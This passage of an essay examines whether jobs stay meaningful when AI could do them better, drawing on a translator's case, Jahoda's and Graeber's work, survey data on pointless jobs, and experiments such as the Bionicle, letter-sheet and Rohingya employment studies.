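# Can Meaningful Human Roles Survive When People Know AI Could Do Them Better?

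## What people get from work, and what it means to be unnecessary

People work for money, but many also get a structure for their day, company, the satisfaction of being good at something, and the knowledge that someone wanted what they made. Philosophers, psychologists and economists have long disagreed about how much these things matter and whether a job is the only place to find them. AI adds the question of whether a job, a craft or a game stays meaningful to someone who knows a machine could do it better. Here, a role is meaningful if the person finds it worth doing for reasons beyond pay.

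Jean-François Cuennet has been a translator for more than thirty years, lately from German into French for Swiss government agencies, NGOs and companies. In the Ara Balears newspaper interview *Now I do believe that machines can affect my profession* (2026), he recalls that the translation programs of fifteen years ago were too bad to worry him. Now machines translate the easy texts and he gets only the difficult ones. He still thinks AI cannot tailor a text to readers from another culture, which requires knowing when to explain a concept, adapt it or leave it out.

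Suppose the next model can do that too. A colleague of his, with the same clients and the same thirty years of experience, compares the model's version of a court ruling with her own and has to admit that the model's is better. Her main client still keeps her on, because the contract has three years left and nobody there wants to end it.

### Usefulness and the difference a person makes

Her translation is as useful to its readers as it would have been before. A French-speaking defendant can still learn from it why he lost. Usefulness here means the value of the result to someone, whoever or whatever produces it. The difference she makes is how much the result depends on her doing the work, compared with what would happen otherwise. A few years ago, the defendant would have waited longer without her or read something worse. Now he would have a better text within a minute without her, so the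 difference she makes is, strictly, a little below zero. Gans (2026) builds an economic model on this distinction in *Replaceable but Employed*. In the model, a capable machine shrinks the difference workers make even if their employer never uses it.

She was always replaceable. If she had fallen ill, another translator would have taken the ruling but would have had to put some other text aside, so her work still meant one more text got translated somewhere. A model that runs in thousands of copies can translate the ruling without delaying any other text.

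In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, the philosopher Harvey Lederman imagines learning that aliens had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming. He judges Fleming's life no worse for it, because Fleming was the one who relieved the suffering, and he concludes that a discovery matters for what it brings about. This is less comforting for the translator, whose trouble isn't that she no longer comes first. The aliens never treated any of Fleming's patients, whereas the model would have served her defendant the same afternoon.

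Translators in 2026 are mostly somewhere between Cuennet's past and the future his colleague imagined, because much of their work is now correcting machine drafts. In *Humanising the text* (2025), the New Zealand translator John Jamieson describes trying this on a Finnish paragraph that had given him trouble. He reports that the program got the content right at once. Most of what he would have changed concerned tone and the relation between writer and reader, such as an "oxygen-free" seminar room where he had a stuffy one. He makes less difference than he used to, and he can say precisely what that difference is. He proposes that translators take up this editing as a vocation. But Antoni Oliver, a specialist in machine translation whom Ara Balears also interviewed, says that finding a machine's errors can be harder than translating from scratch and often pays less.

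### What a job gives besides pay

Even if the translator makes no difference at all, she has kept a good deal. The social psychologist Marie Jahoda, who had studied an Austrian village in the 1930s after its factory closed, later drew up a list of what a job provides. Earning a living is the obvious item, and Jahoda called it the manifest function. The others she called latent, because nobody sets up a job in order to provide them. Paul, Scholl and colleagues (2023), in *Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health*, describe five:

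- Time structure. People who have lived by timetables since kindergarten find it hard to make their own. The translator's Thursday deadline settles what she does on Wednesday.
- Social contact, especially with people outside the family. She argues about a term with the client's lawyer.
- Collective purpose, the feeling of being useful to others as part of something larger than oneself. A court can work in two languages partly because of her.
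- Status. Jahoda thought that other people respect almost any job more than none. The translator has an answer when strangers ask what she does.
- Activity. Jahoda assumed that people drift into idleness unless somebody else sets them goals. Forty pages of ruling get the translator to her desk on a day when she would rather have stayed in bed.

Hobbies and volunteering also supply some of this, but in Jahoda's view they seldom supply enough of it, or supply it regularly enough, to replace a job. She set out to explain why people without work suffer. Someone who has a job but knows it is unnecessary does not fit neatly with either the employed or the unemployed. Such a worker still has the deadline, the lawyer and the forty pages, and for now the respect of strangers. But her sense of collective purpose is at risk, since it is harder to feel part of a joint effort that would go just as well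 without you.

The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed self-determination theory, which describes three things people need, in a job or out of one, to be well and to act from their own motives. Autonomy is acting by one's own choice, as when the translator decides whether to keep a pun. Competence is being effective at something that takes skill, as when she works out a clause that had made no sense to her. Relatedness is a bond with other people, as when she and a colleague read each other's drafts. Deci, Olafsen and Ryan (2017), in *Self-Determination Theory in Work Organizations*, postulate that all employees have these needs, and that meeting them promotes good work and wellbeing.

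A better machine affects relatedness, autonomy and competence differently. Relatedness may hardly change. Autonomy depends a great deal on the employer. A translator who must justify every departure from the machine's draft has much less autonomy than one who may discard it. In *Intrinsic Need Satisfaction*, Baard, Deci and Ryan (2004) treated managers' support for autonomy as a factor separate from the employee's own disposition. The effect on competence is uncertain. People can be effective without being the best, and plenty of them enjoy playing the piano badly. But someone whose confidence has always rested on being better than the alternatives may find it hard to judge themselves by another standard.

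Neither list includes making a difference. Collective purpose and competence come closest, but a person could in principle feel both without making any difference. The question is whether people can keep feeling them for years while knowing this.

### Whether meaning needs a job at all

The economist Daniel Susskind (2023), in *Work and Meaning in the Age of AI*, doubts that work and meaning go together as reliably as people suppose. He points out that economists' textbook models treat work as a burden that people accept for a wage, while some of the best-known economists, including Daron Acemoglu, have argued publicly that good jobs give people a purpose that redistribution cannot. Philosophers have been no more consistent. Aristotle thought the life of an artisan or tradesman ignoble and unfit for a citizen. Marx thought that factory labour kept people from being themselves, but also that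 people flourish only through the right kind of work. On Susskind's reading, the difference seems to depend on how much control the worker has.

Susskind concludes that the tie between work and meaning varies with the person, the period, the place and the job. Where the tie is strong, it shows that a job can be enough to give a life meaning, but not that a job is necessary. He adds that scholars disagree about what "meaning" is. Some think the worker's own view decides whether a job has meaning, while others think a job can lack it however the worker feels.

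If machines took over most paid work, a society would have an income problem (how to get money to people) and a separate meaning problem (how people find purpose once work is no longer central to their lives). A universal basic income, paid to everyone whether or not they work, solves the income problem and leaves people to find purpose for themselves. A job guarantee, which offers a paid job to everyone eligible and does not penalise refusal, makes more sense to someone who believes that people need the job as well as the money. Susskind also argues that a government cannot choose between them without taking a view of what a good life contains, which liberal philosophers have generally wanted governments to avoid. Spencer, in *Envisioning the Future of Work*, finds a similar current split between economists who want technology to keep people in good jobs and "post-work" writers who welcome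 full automation because they think most work under capitalism is meaningless.

Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, grants that there may be ample meaning outside work but thinks that advising people to look for it there misses something. People's sources of meaning grow out of their particular histories, so one cannot always make up for the loss of another. A translator who spent thirty years mastering two legal vocabularies can join a choir and love it, but the choir will not replace what those years of work meant to them. This argument has much less force for the grandchildren of people caught in the transition, who will not have spent decades on such work. Lederman similarly expects that the young would know how to live without needed work, though he is not sure that he could.

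### Four ways of being unnecessary

Arguments about AI and meaning often conflate different situations. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has said that the jobs of the future may look "fake" to us but will still feel important and satisfying to the people who do them. That could be true of a job that somebody needs, a game, or a pointless job, but whether it is true would depend on something different in each case.

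Some work is unnecessary for reasons unrelated to machines. If an employee compiles a weekly summary that no one opens, the summary is useless and the employee makes no difference by producing it. The clearest examples are jobs that the people doing them consider pointless, which the anthropologist David Graeber made famous. Some jobs that governments create to keep people employed produce things people want, while others may not.

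The translator's situation is different because her work is useful, but a machine could do it. Somebody needs the ruling in French, but she no longer has to be the one who translates it. Employees who work alongside AI face this to varying degrees, as do mathematicians in 2026. Some philosophers argue that automation creates an "achievement gap" by removing chances to accomplish things people can take credit for.

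People also do some things for their own sake, such as playing chess or Go or practising a craft for pleasure. The philosopher Bernard Suits described games as "voluntary attempts to overcome unnecessary obstacles", and Lederman extends the idea to marathons, piano pieces and even the race to the South Pole. Nobody else needs the moves of a casual chess game, and a player who let a program choose them would miss the point of playing. How far this applies to other work is disputed. Jason Polak, commenting on Lederman's essay, objected that people watch the high jump to see a human being jump, but want the finished product from art and other intellectual creations. Lederman replied that people might come to value such things differently.

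Finally, people value some roles because a person fills them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests that a robot might one day raise a child more patiently than its parents, and that loving parents would then step aside. Lederman is not convinced, since the value of caring for one another may outweigh doing it worse than a robot would. If so, a machine could not do the same thing better, because being raised by a parent is part of what the child gets. The same is true of some jobs that the public wants humans to do. It is also true of some handmade goods, for which buyers may pay a human-origin premium, extra money because a person made them.

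A preference for reliable work can look like a preference for human work. The Finnish article *Mihin kääntäjiä ja tulkkeja enää tarvitaan tekoälyn aikakaudella?*, whose title asks what translators and interpreters are still needed for in the age of AI, gathers fourteen answers from public bodies, professional associations and people in the trade. The respondents insist that humans remain indispensable, and their reasons include data security, the public's trust and the danger of an error that could cost a life. Better machines could weaken several of those reasons. A wish to have a human in the room would survive any improvement, but workers do not control whether other people have that wish.

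One person can be in several of these positions in the same week. The translator works on contracts that a machine could translate, puts a poem into French on Sunday though nobody asked her to, and has one novelist who asks for her by name.

### AI in December 2026 and the older cases

The strongest AI models now work as agents, carrying out long tasks with little supervision. They often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades. AI has already changed how translation work is divided. Peng Tianyang, who heads a graduate school of translation in Beijing, said in June that companies in China deliver nearly 30% of translation jobs entirely by machine and about 40% as machine drafts that a person then edits (樊文扬, 2026, *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？*).

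A chess engine plays chess better than people but can't do other work, so a discouraged player could always take up another occupation. AI, by contrast, is reaching many occupations within the same few years, including some that a displaced translator might have moved into. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, describe two scenarios. In one, demand for expertise shifts from old work to new, and the hard part is the transition. In the other, more capable and cheaper machines take away the economic value of human expertise. They think some of both is likely. The evidence of how chess players and craftspeople coped with machines comes from periods when most other human expertise kept its economic value.

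Susskind has a similar worry about research on work in general. Researchers have studied the link between work and meaning in societies that revolve around jobs, and their findings may not hold where most adults have none. The findings could overstate or understate the link. For example, being out of work may hurt partly because most other people have jobs, in which case it would hurt less if they did not.

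An older case is a good analogy only if the worker knows about the machine. Lederman recalls William Shanks, who calculated π to 707 digits by hand in 1873, making an error at the 527th, and then spent his mornings for years on a table of reciprocals that by the 1940s a machine could have produced in a day. Shanks had died by then, so he never had to do the work knowing that a machine could do it better. The machine must also do the same task better, which limits what we can learn from pointless jobs and public employment schemes, where no machine outperforms the workers. Someone other than the worker must also want the result, and the worker's income or standing must depend on providing it.

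Chess and Go fit the conditions about the machine as well as any case could, but nobody outside the game needs the moves. Handcrafts have customers, but the factory-made object is often rather different from the handmade one. Employees who work alongside AI, especially mathematicians, are closest to the translator's situation. They also have the least experience of it. Chess players have had since 1997, when a computer beat the world champion in a match, to get used to their machines, while mathematicians have had only months.

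## Jobs and tasks that people think are pointless

A translator who knows a machine could do her job better can still believe that somebody wants the translation. The anthropologist David Graeber wrote about people who think nobody needs what they produce, usually for reasons unrelated to machines. Sociologists and economists have since tried to count these people and find out how they feel. Before he wrote about them, experimenters had already begun making small tasks pointless on purpose to see how participants would respond.

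### Graeber's theory

In 1930 John Maynard Keynes predicted that technology would allow a fifteen-hour working week by the end of the century. In a 2013 essay for the radical magazine *Strike!*, David Graeber argued that Keynes had been right about the technology, but that the spare hours had gone into jobs nobody needs. Graeber reprints the essay in *Bullshit Jobs* (2018) and admits that he wrote it on a hunch. Much of his evidence came from people he had met. One was a school friend who had fronted an indie rock band, then lost his record contract and, with debts and a newborn daughter, gone to law school. He became a corporate lawyer in New York and told Graeber that his job contributed nothing to the world and should not exist.

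Graeber defined a bullshit job as paid work so pointless, unnecessary or harmful that even the person doing it cannot justify it, though they feel obliged to pretend otherwise. He thought the pretending was part of the damage these jobs do. His definition leaves out jobs that are merely bad. Cleaners, for example, may have low pay and rude bosses, but they can see that their work is useful.

Graeber conceded that nobody can measure social value objectively, so he relied on workers' own opinions. He would not contradict people who were convinced their job was worthwhile, but he argued that people who think their own job is useless are mostly right. As a rough check, he suggested imagining that a whole occupation vanished. If nurses or refuse collectors vanished, the results would be immediate and catastrophic, but he was less sure how humanity would suffer without lobbyists or telemarketers.

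Graeber used the term "managerial feudalism" to explain why companies that exist to make money would pay people to do nothing useful. He told The Economist in *Bullshit jobs and the yoke of managerial feudalism* that a manager's prestige, and sometimes salary, depends on how many people they manage. Managers therefore collect assistants as a lord collected retainers, and the assistants design graphics for reports or write for in-house magazines that no one reads. He thought this was most common where profits come from finance, because those firms have less need to invest in making things. In his account, automation had also displaced many workers from useful jobs, and student debt made graduates willing to take whatever paid.

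Graeber had expected 20 to 50 percent of jobs to be pointless, and he saw every reason to believe that the share was rising rapidly. A poll seemed to support his estimate. After somebody put up signs quoting his essay, YouGov (2015) asked British workers whether their job made a meaningful contribution to the world. Half said yes, 13 percent were unsure and 37 percent said no, which is close to the 40 percent in a Dutch poll.

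Graeber also argued that if 37 percent of jobs are pointless, then 37 percent of the remaining jobs exist to support them, like those of the cleaners at a firm that is really a tax dodge. He counted these jobs as pointless too and put the total at slightly over half of all work, though his figures give 60 percent. Soffia, Wood and Burchell (2021), in *Alienation Is Not 'Bullshit'*, object that this contradicts his own rule that workers are the best judges of whether their jobs are useful, because it counts a cleaner's job as pointless even if she thinks it useful.

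### What larger surveys found

In *Socially Useless Jobs*, the economists Dur and van Lent used workers' responses to the statement "My job is useful to society" in the International Social Survey Program. In the 2015 wave, which covered more than 27,000 workers in 37 countries, 8 percent disagreed, 17 percent neither agreed nor disagreed, and close to 75 percent agreed. The share who disagreed was 3 percent in the public sector, 11 percent in business, and close to zero among teachers, firefighters and health workers.

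Graeber was partly right about who these workers are. Finance managers and professionals in sales, marketing and public relations were among the twenty occupations with the highest shares of such workers, all above 14 percent. But the twenty also included economists and, at close to 14 percent, assemblers and machine operators, who make things.

About 77 percent of workers thought it important to have a job that is useful to society. Dur and van Lent compared workers in the same country with similar age, pay, education, job security and prospects. Among those who cared about usefulness, the ones in useless jobs scored about half a point lower for job satisfaction on a seven-point scale. That gap is 45 percent of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely workers' answers varied, and is somewhat larger than the difference a secure job makes. These workers were also less proud of their work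 and more inclined to look for another job. Higher pay did not make up for it, since the gap hardly changed when Dur and van Lent took wages into account.

Survey data do not support Graeber's claim that useless jobs have grown rapidly. Dur and van Lent's original article put the share of useless jobs at 6 percent in 1989, 10 percent in 1997 and 6 percent in 2005. Joanna Syrda of the University of Bath then found that the computer code for 1989 and 2005 had counted people who did not answer as agreeing that their job was useful. Dur and van Lent's *Corrigendum* (2019) raises the figures for those two years to 12 and 10 percent and leaves the 2015 results, including those on satisfaction, unchanged. The corrected share falls from 12 percent in 1989 to 8 percent in 2015, but the countries in the survey changed between waves. After adjusting for that, Dur and van Lent find that the share was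 level across the earlier waves and less than two points lower in 2015 than in 1989, and they still see no clear trend.

Soffia, Wood and Burchell tested the theory on the European Working Conditions Surveys, which are conducted in people's homes. They counted a job as useless if the employee "rarely" or "never" felt they were doing useful work. In their table for 2005, 1,541 of 21,536 employees in 28 countries gave one of those answers, which is 7.2 percent, although their text gives 7.8. The share fell to 5.5 percent in 2010 and 4.8 percent in 2015. In Britain and Ireland, where managerial feudalism should be strong because finance is unusually important, it was 5.6 percent in 2015.

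Their ranking of occupations looks almost like the reverse of Graeber's. Labourers in mining, construction, manufacturing and transport were the most likely to feel useless, at 15.2 percent, compared with 9.7 percent of refuse workers and 1.9 percent of business and administration professionals. The results did not fit Graeber's argument about student debt either. In Britain, 7.2 percent of graduates under thirty felt useless at work, compared with 14.6 percent of non-graduates of the same age.

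Soffia and colleagues agreed with Graeber, however, that people who feel their job is useless have lower wellbeing. They measured wellbeing from 0 to 100 with a standard index of five statements, such as "I have felt cheerful and in good spirits". In 2015, British workers who felt their job was not useful averaged 49.3 and those who felt it was useful averaged 64.5, a large gap for a single feature of a job.

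Still, plenty of people with such jobs seem not to mind. Half of the workers with useless jobs in Dur and van Lent's study did not consider it important to have a useful one, and their loss of satisfaction was about half as large. When YouGov (2024) repeated its poll with 5,889 workers, 33 percent said their job made no meaningful contribution to the world. This group consisted of the 19 percent of all workers who also found their job unfulfilling and the 14 percent who found it fulfilling. So roughly two in five of that group found their job fulfilling, though YouGov did not ask them why.

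### Why the figures disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what the interviewers asked. Britons answered several versions of the question in 2015. Besides the three surveys above, Soffia and colleagues mention Fabian Dekker, who used a different question from the same European survey.

| What workers said in 2015 | Share | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| My job does not make a meaningful contribution to the world | 37% | YouGov |
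| I disagree that my job is useful to society | 10% | Dur and van Lent |
| I doubt the importance of my work | 9% | Dekker |
| I rarely or never have the feeling of doing useful work (Britain and Ireland) | 5.6% | Soffia and colleagues |

A kitchen fitter may well hesitate to claim a meaningful contribution to the world and still be sure that the kitchens are useful. YouGov's question therefore counts many people whose jobs do not meet Graeber's definition. The answers offered also affect the results. Dur and van Lent's respondents had a middle option, which 17 percent across all countries chose. If the only options had been yes, no and unsure, some of them might have said no. Soffia and colleagues counted "sometimes" as useful, which lowers their figure. In another British poll, YouGov asked whether people's jobs were meaningful, and 26 percent thought theirs was not, though only 9 percent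 chose "not meaningful at all".

The sociologist Walo (2023), in *'Bullshit' After All?*, found more support for Graeber in the United States. In a 2015 survey, 1,811 American workers said how often they felt that their work was useful and that it did some good for the people around them and for society. About 19 percent answered "never" or "rarely", roughly four times the European share. The wording of the questions is a likelier explanation for this gap than a real difference in jobs, because having a positive impact on society is a higher standard than doing something useful. When YouGov put its own question to Americans, only 24 percent said that their job made no meaningful contribution, compared with 37 percent of Britons, according to Splinter's *Nearly a quarter of all Americans say their jobs are meaningless*, though the American sample was only 480 people.

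Walo also differs from Soffia and colleagues on which workers feel useless, because he compared workers whose jobs were equally routine, allowed equal autonomy and had equally good management. Before this adjustment, his figures look rather like theirs, ranging from 4.6 percent in education to 31.7 percent among people who drive vehicles or move materials (Dolan, 2023, *New research validates "bullshit jobs" theory*). *Many people feel they work in pointless, meaningless jobs, research confirms* (Trueman, 2023) reports that after the adjustment, people in business, finance and sales were more than twice as likely as others to call their job socially useless. Managers were 1.9 times as likely and office assistants 1.6 times. Among the occupations Graeber had named, only law showed no significant effect.

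Suppose a warehouse worker and a salesman both feel useless. The warehouse worker has a monotonous job and a supervisor who never listens. A clerk in the same conditions might feel just as useless, so the adjustment attributes the feeling to the conditions rather than to warehouse work. The salesman feels useless despite having varied work and a decent boss, so the adjustment does not attribute his feeling to poor conditions. Soffia and colleagues did not adjust in this way. Their ranking shows who most often feels useless, while Walo's analysis shows whether the kind of work matters once conditions are equal. They can both be right, and Walo found that poor conditions had effects of their own.

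Neither ranking can show whether the jobs are actually useless. Walo told Dolan that his article could not prove that they are, and he says in the University of Zurich's *Many people feel their jobs are pointless* that bad working conditions may make useful work seem pointless.

### What makes a job feel useless

Soffia and colleagues compared nearly sixty features of people's jobs with the feeling of doing useful work. Having a boss who respects you as a person had the strongest link, with a rank correlation of 0.32 (0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one), followed by being able to apply your own ideas, also at 0.32. The correlation was 0.29 for having enough time to get the job done, 0.28 for help from colleagues, and 0.27 for praise from the boss for good work. These correlations are moderate. Pay was not among the thirteen features above 0.2.

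From this they draw an account that owes more to Marx than to Graeber. Marx held that wage labour frustrates people's need to develop their abilities. Soffia and colleagues add, following the philosopher Jon Elster, that people also need others to see and confirm those abilities. A refuse collector can therefore feel useless in a job that a city could not do without, because disrespect keeps him from seeing what he contributes. Graeber took the feeling as accurate evidence that a job was pointless, whereas Soffia and colleagues think it mostly reflects how the boss treats the worker.

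Dur and van Lent found no link with management, but they compared only the average quality of manufacturing management in fourteen countries. A country's average can hide many bad supervisors, so the individual answers are better evidence here.

Still, each person gave these answers in a single interview. The low wellbeing of people who feel useless could come from the job. But Soffia and colleagues acknowledge that the cause could also be reversed, since someone who is depressed may underrate their own work, and might well underrate their boss too. Or a bullying manager could be causing both the misery and the feeling of uselessness. Repeating the survey every five years does not help, because the interviewers talk to different people each time. Telling these explanations apart would require following the same workers as they changed jobs or bosses, and Soffia and colleagues knew of no dataset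 that did this with the right questions.

### Making a task pointless on purpose

An experimenter can avoid this problem by choosing at random who does the pointless work. In *Man's search for meaning*, Ariely, Kamenica and Prelec (2008) paid forty male students at Harvard to build forty-piece Lego figures called Bionicles, which took about ten minutes each at first. The students only had to decide when to stop. They got $2.00 for the first figure and 11 cents less for each one after that, down to a minimum of 2 cents.

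For half of the students, the finished figures accumulated on the desk. The other half were called the "Sisyphus" group, after the king in Greek myth who must forever roll a boulder uphill. Each of them had only two boxes of parts. While a student built his second figure, the experimenter took the first one apart and put the pieces back in the box, so from the third figure on the student was rebuilding what he had already built.

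The students who kept their figures built 10.6 on average, while the Sisyphus group built 7.2. The median student in the first group continued until the pay per figure fell to $1.01, and the median Sisyphus student stopped at $1.40. The figures were identical and of no use to anyone in either group, so taking them apart only made their uselessness hard to ignore. When the researchers paid other people to predict the outcome, most got the direction right but guessed about half the size of the effect.

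In the first group, faster builders built many more figures, as one would expect, since they earned more per hour. The correlation between speed and output was 0.84. In the Sisyphus group it was only 0.25, which could be chance. Because people speed up with practice, Ariely and colleagues also looked at speed on the first figure alone, and found the same contrast. They had thought that workers with no feeling for the task might calculate more coldly and so respond more to their own speed. Instead, output in the Sisyphus group depended less on speed, and these students seem to have stopped caring whether they were good at the task.

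Their other experiment used 104 students at MIT, who searched sheets of random letters for ten places where two s's stood side by side. The first sheet paid 55 cents and each further sheet 5 cents less. The treatment of the finished sheets varied as follows:

- In the Acknowledged group, students wrote their names on the sheets, and the experimenter looked over each one and filed it. They completed 9.03 sheets on average.
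- In the Ignored group, the experimenter put each sheet on a tall pile without looking at it. They completed 6.77.
- In the Shredded group, the experimenter put each sheet straight into a shredder. They completed 6.34.

Students in the Shredded group wanted almost twice as much money to keep working as those in the Acknowledged group, whose sheets the experimenter glanced at and filed. If they had cared only about money, they should have accepted less, since nobody could have caught them cheating. Almost half of the Acknowledged group worked until the pay reached zero. The gap between the Ignored and Shredded groups was small and could be due to chance, so having somebody glance at the page mattered far more than whether the page survived.

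Ariely and colleagues suggest that people also dislike pointless tasks because ordering someone to do one is a good way to assert power over them. Guards in prison films make inmates dig holes and fill them in again for this reason. This explanation would fit with the survey result about respectful managers.

The laboratory experiments used small groups of 20 or 35 students, who worked for an hour or so and were not employees. In *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, Chandler and Kapelner (2012) adapted the letter-sheet experiment for a real labour market, Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small sums. They hired 2,471 workers in the United States and India, who did not know that they were in an experiment. The task was to click on the centre of each of 90 cells in a medical image. Workers earned 10 cents for the first image, 9 for the next, and so on down to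 2 cents.

Chandler and Kapelner told one group that they were marking tumour cells for cancer researchers who had more images than they could handle, and thanked them for their help. A second group heard only that they were marking "objects of interest". A third group heard the same, and also that nobody would record their work. Everyone had to watch an unpaid video and pass a quiz before starting, so they had plenty of opportunity to leave.

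| | Told it helps cancer research | Told nothing | Told nobody will record it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed at least one image | 80.6% | 76.2% | 72.3% |
| Completed five or more | 45.6% | 37.1% | 34.3% |
| Average earnings per hour | $1.34 | $1.41 | $1.49 |
| Rated meaningfulness (out of 5) | 4.37 | 3.54 | 3.44 |

People given a purpose did more work for less money. Discarding the work did not significantly reduce the number of images people completed, much as the shredder had made little difference to the number of sheets. But it did make workers less accurate. They hit the centre of about 7 percentage points fewer cells than those who were told nothing. Part of this drop is sensible, because there is no reason to aim carefully if nobody will use the result.

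The ratings may be skewed, because only people who finished at least one image gave them, and those who found the task most pointless had probably already quit. Workers whose labels were discarded did not rate the task significantly lower than workers who knew nothing about its purpose. Some in this second group had guessed at a purpose, including one who thought the "objects" were cells and found that quite interesting. Chandler and Kapelner expect their results to hold for temporary work and piecework, but not for long-term employment.

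### Pointless activity against doing nothing

*Idleness aversion and the need for justifiable busyness* (Hsee, Yang and Wang, 2010) compared pointless activity with idleness. According to Big Think, nearly a hundred students filled in a survey and then had fifteen minutes before the next one. They could hand in the first survey nearby and wait, or walk to a more distant drop-off point and back. Without a reason to walk, students chose to sit. Even a flimsy reason was enough to get them to walk, and those who walked were happier afterwards.

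People who choose to walk may just be cheerful people, so Hsee and colleagues also ordered some students to walk and others to wait. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Paradox of Idleness* reports that the walkers were again happier. Another task, according to *Are You Keeping Busy?*, was to take a bracelet apart and put it back together, which is close to what happened to the Bionicles.

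The Psychologist quotes a suggestion by Hsee and colleagues that governments could make idle citizens happier by having them build useless bridges, but their evidence covers only a quarter of an hour. The people who wrote to Graeber had spent months or years in jobs they thought useless, some with hardly anything to do. He told The Economist that most reported being miserable, with depression and anxiety that lifted once they got what they considered real work. Their accounts are weak evidence for a different reason, because people who are content with a pointless job have little reason to write to an anthropologist about it.

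Both findings can be true. A task with no purpose can supply two of Jahoda's latent benefits, activity and a structure for the day, at least for a while, but it cannot supply the sense of contributing to something. Hsee's students also did not have to pretend that their walk mattered, whereas Graeber's definition includes that pretence.

### Pointless work and replaceable work

A better machine need not cause any of the things that hurt people in these studies. The translator's work would become pointless in the experimenters' sense if her client commissioned a translation, filed it unread and sent the defendant the model's version, leaving her like the MIT students whose work was shredded. If she spent her days approving drafts she wasn't allowed to alter, she would lose the chance to use her own ideas, which was among the strongest correlates of feeling useful in the European data. Her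 supervisor might stop commenting on her choices because the machine's were good enough. An employer could also do all of these things without a better machine. As long as the defendant reads her version and somebody at the court notices when she has solved a hard clause, she has lost only the knowledge that he needed her for it.

Graeber did not have to separate these cases because his two standards for a worthwhile job always agreed in his examples. The first was that the job provides something that people want or that improves their lives, and the second was that people would miss it if it vanished. Nursing met both, since nobody would do the nursing if nurses vanished. With a capable translation model, a job can meet the first standard and fail the second. If every legal translator vanished tomorrow, the rulings might still appear in French, so by the second standard a legal translator's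 job would start to look pointless, like a telemarketer's, even though it would be as good as ever by the first. The first standard is what this report calls usefulness, and the second is what it calls the difference made, applied to a whole occupation instead of to one person.

What a worker would want from AI also depends on this distinction. An employee who compiles a summary that no one opens loses nothing by handing the task to an AI, and many workers do want to hand over their pointless tasks. The translator, however, would lose the part of her job that she values.

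The experiments do not quite test whether being needed matters by itself. Chandler and Kapelner's most motivated workers had been thanked, told that the work served a good cause, and asked for help by researchers who could not keep up. Nobody knows which of these motivated them. If the researchers had added that a program could label the images equally well, the thanks and the good cause would have remained, but the plea for help would have lost its basis. Ariely's MIT students must have known that a computer could find pairs of letters instantly, yet almost half of those whose sheets the experimenter filed worked until the pay ran out. That is mildly encouraging, though the students also knew that the experimenter was studying people and had no use for a computer's answers.

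The survey questions also fail to separate whether the work is useful from whether the worker is needed to do it. If an interviewer asked the translator whether her job is useful to society, she could truthfully say yes, because a defendant reads the ruling, or no, because he would have read it without her. Dur and van Lent's 8 percent and the 4.8 percent that Soffia and colleagues found both date from 2015, when few workers had any reason to distinguish the two questions.

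## Jobs created so that people have work

When nobody is hiring, a government can create jobs for people who want them. People who take these jobs usually know why the jobs exist. Unlike the translator, they do work that no machine does better, but they too can wonder whether anybody would mind if they stopped. Economists have compared them with people who stayed unemployed and, in one experiment, with people who received the same money without working.

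### Marienthal after the factory closed

Marienthal, part of the Austrian municipality of Gramatneusiedl, depended on a single factory. When the factory closed during the Great Depression, most residents lost their jobs. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied the town with other researchers in the early 1930s and published *Die Arbeitslosen von Marienthal* ("The Unemployed of Marienthal") in 1933. According to Kasy and Lehner's *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (2025), the team arrived without a fixed list of questions, gathered surveys, official records and its own observations, and developed its categories from that material.

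They sorted the unemployed into four types: unbroken, resigned, desperate and apathetic. Besides the poverty, they documented damage to people's outlook, their attitude to the future, the structure of their days and the cohesion of the town. One woman said that going back to the factory would be the happiest day of her life, and not only because of the money. She said of being at home that "stuck here alone between one's own four walls, one isn't really alive". Lazarsfeld and a colleague later reviewed more than a hundred Depression-era studies of unemployment. They concluded that people without work mostly became apathetic and lost their confidence and sense of purpose, and did not turn to radical politics.

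The Marienthal study had no comparison group, such as a similar town whose factory had stayed open. Residents also lost their jobs and wages at the same time, so the study could not show how much harm each loss caused. According to Jahoda's theory of latent benefits, a job matters apart from its wages. Testing this requires studying people who have the money but not the work.

### The same money with and without work

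*The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) reports such a test in the camps in Bangladesh where Rohingya refugees from Myanmar live. The refugees cannot legally take formal jobs there, and only 11 percent of participants had worked in the previous month. Seventy-eight percent of participants scored as depressed on a standard questionnaire.

The researchers enrolled 745 adults in 149 blocks of the camps and randomly assigned each block to one of three groups for eight weeks. Everyone answered a five-minute survey each week. One group received a token fee for this, another received a large fee, and the third got a part-time job that paid as much as the large fee.

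The job was to walk around the block four times a day and tally what fifteen neighbours were doing. The worksheets had pictures of activities such as napping, fetching water and sitting at a tea stall, so workers didn't need to be able to read. The work took about two and a half hours a day, three days a week. Staff checked the sheets and could withhold pay for repeated mistakes. Each week, at least 98 percent of workers completed their sheets.

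| | Small fee | Large fee | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 165 | 165 | 415 |
| Weekly pay, in taka | 50 | 450 | about 450 |
| Wellbeing index | baseline | +0.06 | +0.21 |
| Depression (plus means less) | baseline | +0.01 | +0.24 |
| Life satisfaction | baseline | +0.23 | +0.29 |

The wellbeing index combines depression, stress, life satisfaction, sociability, self-worth, sense of control and sense of stability, each expressed in standard deviations. The index rose clearly with the job, while the 0.06 rise with cash could be due to chance. For comparison, a year of weekly counselling sessions for Rohingya mothers in the same camps reduced depression by 0.15, and refugees who had lost a friend or relative to the violence in Myanmar scored 0.26 worse than the others.

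Life satisfaction is the exception, since money alone raised it nearly as much as the job did. People may have given the answers they thought an employer wanted, but the workers also did better on memory and arithmetic tests, which are harder to fake. Six weeks after the job ended, they still reported less stress and better health than the group paid the small fee.

### How many would work for nothing

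Hussam and colleagues then offered the workers a surprise ninth week. They explained that money was running short and asked what pay each person would accept, including none. The answers were binding, and 99 percent of those who wanted the week completed it.

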